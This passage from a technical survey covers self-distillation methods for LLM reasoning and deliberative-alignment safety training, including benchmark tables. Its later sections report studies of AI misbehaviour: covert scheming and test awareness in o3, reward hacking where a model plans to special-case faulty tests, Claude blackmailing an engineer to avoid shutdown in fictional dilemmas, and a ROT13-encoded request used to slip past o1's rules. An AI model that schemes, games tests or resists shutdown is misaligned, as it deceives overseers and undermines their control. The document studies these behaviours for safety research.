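| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% |

Only the smallest model gained much. Zhao and colleagues also report higher OPSD scores that beat GRPO at every model size, but they chose the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark to get these. OPSD's clearer advantage is that it generates fewer tokens. It used one rollout of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight rollouts of up to 16,000 each.

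SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), the method of Hübotter and colleagues, gives its scorer an error message, the results of failed tests or a successful rollout for the same question, so it does not need a reference solution. On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, and its responses were up to 11 times shorter. But when every rollout fails and the environment returns only a zero, SDPO has nothing useful to give the scorer.

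The third founding paper, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), applies the idea to learning new skills without forgetting old ones. The scorer sees an expert's demonstration, and the scorer's parameters slowly follow the writer's. After training on each of three new skills, the model averaged 64.5, 65.4 and 65.4 on six older benchmarks, so the choice of skill barely affected what it retained. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) explains that this method uses the KL divergence from the writer to the scorer, the opposite direction to OPSD.

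### Richer help and fewer expressions of doubt

Training that shortens traces can also reduce accuracy. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models with SDPO on a broad set of mathematics problems. The traces became shorter, as before, but accuracy fell.

Kim and colleagues define the *richness* of the help c as the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about an ideal response y*:

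I(y*; c | x) = H(y* | x) − H(y* | x, c)

where H is entropy. They don't calculate this number. They rank four kinds of help by it, using the fact that a text derived from a solution cannot contain more information about the ideal response than the solution itself. This puts the full solution at the top and no help at the bottom, but it doesn't settle the order of the two in between, which Kim and colleagues also rank.

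They then had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B write solutions to 100 problems with each kind of help, and counted how often it used ten words that express uncertainty, such as "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "alternatively".

| Help in the prompt | Correct | Tokens | Uncertainty words | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning block | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
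| A trace the model wrote from the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Much of the drop in uncertainty words comes from the shorter text, but their frequency relative to text length also falls by two thirds. The second row shows that help can greatly raise accuracy while barely changing the style of reasoning.

With SDPO and full solutions, the same model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. The drop was 45.9% for Qwen3-1.7B and 12.1% for Qwen3-8B, both with thinking on. Removing the reasoning block from the solutions made the drop smaller, but the DeepSeek model still ended below its starting accuracy. SFT on traces written with the full solution in view did even more harm, as in the experiments by Lee and colleagues.

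For example, the SDPO-trained model failed an AIME problem that asks how many ways a grid of two rows and three columns can be filled with digits so that the rows, read as numbers, sum to 999 and the columns, read the same way, sum to 99. Each column's digits must add up to 9, and the top row's digits must add up to 8, which leaves 45 grids. The model derived both conditions but used only the first when it counted, and answered 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. It checked its work against the example in the problem, which satisfies both conditions and so could not reveal the mistake. The GRPO-trained model tested several more grids and answered 45.

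To test whether losing these words causes harm, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty for using the ten words, even in correct rollouts. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. This supports the idea that losing the words lowers accuracy, but penalizing any ten common words might also disrupt a model's writing, and they did not run a control that penalized other words.

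Accuracy does not always drop, but SDPO's successes came from narrower tasks. The chemistry set, for example, has 2,400 questions of only six types. SDPO beat GRPO by 48.8% to 41.2% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench v6, where training and testing use the same 131 questions, although testing uses extra hidden cases. Kim and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on mathematics sets of different sizes. With 1 to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on those problems with responses up to eight times shorter, but with 512 it fell behind GRPO.

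On unseen competition problems, by contrast, SDPO did worst after training on the fewest problems, and it stayed below the untrained model even with the full set of about 14,000. The similarity between training and test problems therefore seems to matter more than the number of training problems, because a model can solve familiar problems without doubt but needs it to notice its mistakes on new ones.

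### Why writing on-policy does not prevent this

On-policy writing ensures that the model trains on text it would produce itself, but the targets at each position come from a copy that has the solution, so the model may not be able to justify them from the problem alone. When the writer pauses to reconsider, the scorer usually has no reason to. Kim and colleagues measured the divergence between the two at individual words and found that it was up to 6.8 times the average at "Hmm" and up to 2.6 times at "Wait".

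Suppose a model makes an undetected mistake in 20% of its attempts at a certain step, and writing "Wait" leads to a check that would find it. The scorer can compare the step with the solution, so it gives "Wait" a probability of 99% after a mistake and 1% after a correct step. The writer cannot tell the two cases apart. The closest it can get to the scorer, by OPSD's measure, is the average:

0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 1% = 21%

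The writer then misses about four mistakes in five, although checking every time would take only a few tokens. With the KL divergence in the other direction, the best match is a normalized geometric mean, which is only 6%. This may be one reason OPSD worked better with the direction it uses. After 50 steps, Qwen3-1.7B's score on AIME 2025 rose from 36.7% to 43.9% with that direction and to 37.5% with the other.

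An exact posterior would leave the probability of a check unchanged after a correct step, where checking neither helps nor hurts, and raise it after a mistake, where checking makes success more likely. A model with a solution in its prompt instead discourages checking, because it writes as if it had already solved the problem.

Asking the scorer to sound less certain is not enough. Kim and colleagues told it to reason from scratch and to include as much uncertainty as possible. When it wrote under this instruction, its traces grew from 1,873 to 3,098 tokens, far short of 13,054, and the trained model still lost much of its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues limit how much any one vocabulary entry can add to the loss, because words such as "wait", "maybe" and "so" otherwise dominate it. This prevented an early collapse, but they note that training beyond 100 steps can still cause one.

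### The answer and the worked solution

A worked solution contains the answer, a line of reasoning and an example of what a solution looks like. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) separates the effects of these by changing only what the scorer sees. Its method, CANON, uses no known answers. The model attempts each problem 32 times, and the scorer sees the most confident attempt among those that reach the most common answer.

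For each of two benchmarks, AMC 2023 (a mathematics competition) and GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was trained on the problems without their answers and then tested on the same problems.

| What the scorer sees besides the problem | AMC 2023 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.0% | 43.9% |
| A placeholder with no content | 66.6% | 44.8% |
| The most common answer only | 69.5% | 47.2% |
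| A solution to another problem | 69.9% | 47.7% |
| A solution with the most common answer | 76.5% | 54.6% |
| A solution verified as correct | 76.9% | 62.5% |

The bare answer gives about a third of CANON's gain. The worked solution adds another 7.0 and 7.4 points, so most of the gain comes from reasoning about the problem at hand. Even the first third may have little to do with knowing the answer, because a solution to the wrong problem does as well as the bare answer.

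How the model learns from that reasoning also matters. SFT on the same solutions reached only 67.4% on AMC, compared with 76.5% for CANON. Rollouts that end in a minority answer contribute too, since leaving them out lowered CANON's score to 73.0%.

CANON helped with some problems that the model had never solved, but not reliably. The model had failed 12 AMC problems in all 32 test attempts, and after training it solved four of them at least once. In a separate check on ten such problems, it succeeded in only 2.5% of its attempts.

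The scorer had to stay frozen. When it shared its parameters with the writer throughout training, accuracy on another set of problems fell to zero, compared with 72.1% for a frozen scorer. Within five steps, the loss was also zero and every response ran to the length limit without an answer. A zero loss means only that the scorer's and writer's predictions agree, which can happen when the model writes text so predictable that seeing the solution no longer changes the scorer's predictions.

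Kim and colleagues saw a milder version of this. A scorer that moved even 5% of the way towards the writer at each update did more harm than a frozen one, because as the writer grew more confident, so did the scorer, which then trained the writer to be more confident still. A frozen scorer isn't always necessary, though. SDPO normally uses a slowly moving scorer, and Pan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Generated Responses*, improved two models while using the current model as both writer and scorer.

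### An audit in four tests

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) examines whether OPSD's gains come from the solution at all, using Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics. For a solution to help, the scorer must be able to use it (*source*), the scorer's predictions must contain useful guidance (*encoding*), the writer must learn from those predictions (*transmission*), and the writer must apply what it learned when it works alone (*expression*).

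**Source.** Seeing a problem's solution helps the scorer solve it. On problems that the 8B model had failed 12 times, it succeeded in none of its new attempts without the solution and in 58.6% of them with it. With the solution to a different problem, it succeeded in only 1.4%. When the models continued from a trace that contained a mistake, seeing the solution raised their success rate by 22.5 to 26.0 percentage points.

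But they could not reliably locate the mistake. When asked whether a partial trace was correct so far, they identified only 13.0% to 25.5% of the faulty ones, even with the solution. They may have recovered by following the solution instead of diagnosing the error. The scorer in the earlier example caught 99% of mistakes, so real guidance about when to check may be much worse than in that example.

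Adding the solution changed the scorer's predictions in every setting, but the changes didn't consistently separate good reasoning from bad. In most settings, how much the scorer disagreed with a trace predicted whether the trace was incorrect little better than chance. Qiu and Agarwal also let the scorer choose among four possible continuations just before a known mistake. Compared with the writer's own choice, this raised the success rate by 5.7 points for the 1.7B model and 0.7 points for the 4B model, and lowered it by 1.2 points for the 8B model. The last two differences are within the margin of error.

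Much of what the writer learns does not come from the solution. Qiu and Agarwal repeated OPSD with a scorer that saw only the problem. As in the original method, thinking was on for the scorer and off for the writer. After one pass through 3,200 problems, they tested the models on five sets of competition problems with thinking off. Models trained without solutions outscored those trained with them by 15.2 points at 4B and 8.6 points at 8B. At 1.7B the difference was 1.4 points, within the margin of error.

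In longer runs on small sets of problems, the 4B and 8B models gained 16.0 to 22.7 points on the competition problems when the scorer was not given the solutions, and 5.7 to 10.7 points when it was. So models of these sizes improved without the solutions, and giving them to the scorer seems to have reduced the gain. With thinking on, as in Zhao and colleagues' tests, scorers with and without the solutions gave similar results.

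Qiu and Agarwal call this *reasoning arbitrage*. The model already reasons better with thinking on, and distillation transfers some of that reasoning to the mode with thinking off. This can make the model cheaper to use, but it does not teach the model to solve problems that were beyond it. Models were trained for about 16 passes on a set of problems they had failed in all 16 attempts with thinking off. Afterwards, they succeeded in only 3.2% to 7.2% of attempts with thinking off, compared with 61.7% to 78.2% with thinking on. The sets were small, so the 16 passes amounted to at most about 30 updates.

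Pan and colleagues also found large gains without supplied solutions. Their scorer is given only the model's own finished attempt, and training gives more weight to attempts that the original model rates highly or whose tokens the writer was unsure about. Over 11 benchmarks, Qwen3-4B rose from 61.6% to 70.5% with this method, compared with 65.0% with OPSD using a larger model's solutions. Qwen3-8B scored 74.6% before training, 76.7% with this method and 74.6% with OPSD.

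**Expression.** In the last test, another model marked the mistakes in failed traces, and the scorer used the solution to write corrections. Qiu and Agarwal then trained the writer on these corrections by SFT. The writer got better at predicting corrections for new problems, but it did worse than after ordinary OPSD when it had to continue from a mistake by itself. Replacing all OPSD updates with corrections also lowered accuracy on the competition problems, by 7.3 points at 4B and 2.4 at 8B. The pilot was small, with 20 to 25 test problems per model, and the untrained models could already solve most of them.

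Solutions can still help. When both copies have thinking on, a scorer without the solution makes exactly the same predictions as the untrained writer, so any change must come from the solution. In this setting, ordinary OPSD finished 1.9 to 3.6 points below the untrained models after 100 steps, while Purified OPSD finished 0.7 to 1.9 points above them. Purified OPSD is a variant that discounts the part of the scorer's signal that depends only on the solution and keeps the targets close to the original model's predictions.

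CANON's gains cannot come from a difference in thinking mode either, since both copies work without thinking and a placeholder gives almost no improvement. Yet Qiu and Agarwal found no lasting gain from ordinary OPSD when the modes matched. The source of the solutions may explain this. OPSD's solutions come from a stronger model, whereas CANON's are written by the model itself, including those verified as correct. A scorer that has just processed a solution in the writer's own style may give targets that the writer can reach more easily. But CANON also trains on complete responses and for only about a dozen updates, so the source may not be the reason. Running CANON with a stronger model's solutions would help settle this.

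## Deliberative alignment: safety reasoning written with the rules in the prompt

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a training method meant to teach reasoning models to recall and apply written safety rules unprompted. Unlike self-distillation, which keeps the solution out of the writer's prompt, this method puts the rules in that prompt and deletes them afterward, as STaR does with its marked answers. OpenAI first used the method for its o-series models.

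### The pipeline

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Each request in a large collection has a safety category, such as privacy or illicit behavior. The developer adds the rules for that category to the prompt, and the model writes its reasoning and a reply.
3. A judge model that also sees the rules filters the results.
4. The developer deletes the rules and fine-tunes the model on the bare request, followed by the reasoning and the reply.
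5. Reinforcement learning continues the training, with rewards from a model that sees the rules.

People don't have to write any of the reasoning or replies. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) says that the filter in step 3 removes examples with unsafe *answers*, so the rules' influence on the reasoning passes into the training data.

Training taught o1 the policy, so the prompt does not need to contain it, as one example shows. A user asked how to take payments for a pornography site in a way the police could not trace. The user had encoded the request with ROT13, a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places, and told the model to answer without printing the decoded text. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the message, wrote "Let's check the policy", classified the request as one for help with breaking the law, and concluded that the cipher was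 a trick, so it refused.

Safety rules suit this technique better than mathematical hints do, because a rule about privacy applies to thousands of requests, while a hint usually helps with only one problem. The model can therefore learn the rule itself, so high hint reliance is not a problem here. When a trace quotes a rule, the quoted words are improbable without the rule in the prompt, but they are what OpenAI wants the model to learn.

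The original test scores are now mainly of historical interest. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 resisted more attempts to get around its rules and refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But o1 differed from those models in much more than its safety training.

Yuan and colleagues later found a weakness in the instructions that the model received while writing its traces. The model was told to either comply or refuse, so its decision depended on how a request sounded. For example, o3 gave the electrical details of igniting a firework material from a distance when the request was worded neutrally, but refused a blunter request for the same information. The instructions for GPT-5 instead let the model answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or refuse and offer alternatives. The reward in reinforcement learning also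 changed, to a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. In a controlled comparison, the new version was safer on ambiguous requests and more helpful overall. Because both stages of training changed, the comparison does not show how much the new traces contributed.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, applied the method to *scheming*, the secret pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues trained o3 and o4-mini with rules against deception and covert action. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' reasoning often included statements that the situation might be a test, and experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the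 improvement may therefore disappear when a model treats a situation as real.

### What the fine-tuning stage contributes

OpenAI combines fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, but *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used fine-tuning alone. DeepSeek-R1 wrote traces for 40,961 harmful requests with the relevant rules in its prompt. One trace, for a request to write a deceptive email that would steal banking details, cites rule 1 of a privacy policy, although the training prompt does not contain that policy. GPT-4o then scored each example for safety, use of the relevant rules and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 examples received full marks on all three, and the researchers chose 1,000 of these to cover a range of categories and sources.

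They trained two kinds of model on these examples, both with the reasoning included and with it removed. One kind had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces, and the other normally answers directly. The table shows the average share of safe responses across four benchmarks.

| Model | Before | Reasoning and replies | Replies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.1% |
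| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% |
| Qwen-1.5B-Instruct | 81.6% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 80.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Llama-8B-Instruct | 85.0% | 91.4% | 97.7% |

The reasoning helped all three reasoning models, especially the smallest, but the other three models did slightly better without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar style disrupts ordinary models' existing safety habits. This is consistent with the results on fit in mathematics, since DeepSeek-R1's traces should be much closer to in-distribution for models trained on its writing.

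The strict filter also improved results. The 1.5B and 7B reasoning models reached only 76.0% and 83.9% when trained on 1,000 lower-scoring examples. General reasoning ability fell by about one point on average across five models, but the trained models refused more harmless requests. Adding harmless examples partly corrected this but lowered safety by 3.7 points.

These experiments do not isolate the effect of having the rules in the prompt, because DeepSeek-R1 never answered the same requests without them. The nearest comparison is with SafeChain, an older set of safety traces that do not cite explicit policies. With 1,000 of its examples, the same two models reached 66.1% and 67.1%, but SafeChain also differs in its requests and filtering. The form of the guidance may matter too, since *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), which builds on the same method, reports better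 results from adding example cases than from rule lists alone.

Fine-tuning on such traces can leave old behavior unchanged. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six ordinary models on rule-guided traces from seven reasoning models. The trained models imitated the reasoning but still sometimes gave harmful answers, often to requests they answered safely in most of eight attempts. In the harmful answers, the trained model's token probabilities were closer to the original model's, which suggests that fine-tuning had not changed the behavior that produced these answers.

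Pathmanathan and Huang used this finding to choose among eight responses to each request, picking the one for which the trained model's internal state was least similar to the original model's. This reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, and by 22% to 48% when the models had also gone through reinforcement learning, so the habits had survived both stages.

Fine-tuning can nevertheless account for much of a model's measured safety. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that received only SFT scored much like the production models on safety benchmarks. This result concerns Google's fine-tuning data in general, not traces written with rules that were later removed from the prompt.

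### A harmful prompt that survives filtering

The same procedure can teach a model something its developer does not want. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, which studied *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits how its work is graded instead of doing the task properly. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case as an exception.

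1. The sampling prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this required special exceptions, and warned that it would otherwise receive no reward. The model exploited the tests in 28% of its programs.
2. The researchers sampled ten responses per problem and selected honest ones. A judge model removed any remaining exploits, and a manual check caught two or three more. This left 146 examples.
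3. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the instruction to exploit the tests, and another copy with the instruction still in the prompt.
4. They tested both copies on new problems of the same kind, with and without the instruction.

Although every training example ended in an honest program, the copy trained without the instruction exploited the tests significantly more often than the original model. The copy trained with the instruction did so less often. Training on honest examples with the instruction deleted produced nearly as much exploitation as training only on exploits with the instruction kept. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because keeping the instruction lets a model learn to exploit tests only when told to.

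Azarbal and colleagues attribute the increase to the reasoning that preceded the honest programs. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, the task was to return the largest of three numbers, but one test gave 10 as the correct answer when the largest was 30. In its reasoning, the model planned to return the first number in certain cases to satisfy the test. The program it then wrote returned the largest number, so it passed the filter, and fine-tuning made the dishonest plan more probable along with the honest program.

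Another possible explanation is *subliminal learning*, in which a model's outputs pass a trait to a model trained on them, through patterns with no visible connection to the trait. This works mainly between models that share the same starting parameters, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. Exploitation rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had exploited the tests often before training. But in every model, deleting the instruction led to more exploitation than keeping it, so subliminal learning cannot be the whole explanation.

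Probability theory shows why the filter is not enough. Let x be the problem, g the deleted prompt and r the reasoning. Among the examples that pass the filter, the share with reasoning r is proportional to

π(r | x, g) × P(honest program | x, g, r)

The filter adds the second factor, but the first still depends on g. Suppose the prompt makes the model focus on passing the tests in 50% of its traces, and half of these lead to an exploit, compared with 6% of the others. The overall exploit rate is then 28%, as in the experiment. After filtering, 35% of the remaining traces still focus on the tests.

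Suppose also that without the prompt, the original model focuses on the tests in 5% of its traces, so it exploits them about 8% of the time. Training on the filtered examples raises the share of traces that focus on the tests to 35%. The honest endings halve the chance of an exploit after either kind of reasoning, but the overall rate still rises from about 8% to about 11%. If the model had started with 60% of its traces focused on the tests, the same training would have reduced exploitation from 32% to 11%. The same mechanism could therefore explain both the increase in GPT-4o and the decrease in the GPT-4.1 models.

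The evidence for this mechanism is incomplete. The researchers did not train a model on the programs alone or on rewritten reasoning, which would have shown more directly whether the reasoning causes the effect. They observed the effect only in this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they do not think it explains why leading models exploit tests.

The argument about filtering applies to any guiding prompt that a developer later deletes. A hint can affect the steps that lead to a correct mathematical answer, and a model can plan to cheat before it writes an honest program, so a filter that checks only the final output cannot rule out either. Checking the reasoning as well, as the STAR-1 filter does, removes some of this influence, though a judge can miss it, as it can in answer-guided chains.

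### Choosing what the deleted prompt teaches

Anthropic has used the same effect to improve a model's behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first had Claude respond to thousands of similar dilemmas and kept only the responses that avoided the harmful action. Training on about 10,000 of these reduced the rate of harmful actions in the tests from 22% to 15%.

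They then added instructions to the system prompt while Claude wrote its responses, and removed those instructions before training. The most effective instructions told Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly within established rules and leave final decisions to humans. After the same kind of filtering, training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%. They repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 examples in each set and got similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

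Both sets of responses showed Claude behaving well, but those written with the instructions more often discussed its ethics and values. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from good reasons than from good actions alone. The reasons were part of the visible response because Claude's separate reasoning mode was off, so the result is more direct evidence about deleted prompts in general than about hidden reasoning traces.

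Generating responses with instructions in the prompt, then deleting the instructions before training, does not always work this well. In another dataset, users asked Claude for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. Claude wrote its first response with instructions to follow Anthropic's *constitution*, a document that describes how Claude should behave, then rewrote the response with the relevant section of the constitution in view. Training on the rewritten responses reduced the rate of harmful actions in the tests to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting step.

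Developers can also train with a prompt that invites more misbehavior than the sampling prompt. In later work, Azarbal describes sampling responses under prompts that discourage misbehavior, then training on them under prompts that are more tolerant of it, so that the model learns to behave well even when its prompt leaves room for bad behavior. Kutasov and colleagues similarly report that harmful actions fell further when the training data paired a prompt telling Claude to stop at nothing to achieve its goals with a well-behaved response.
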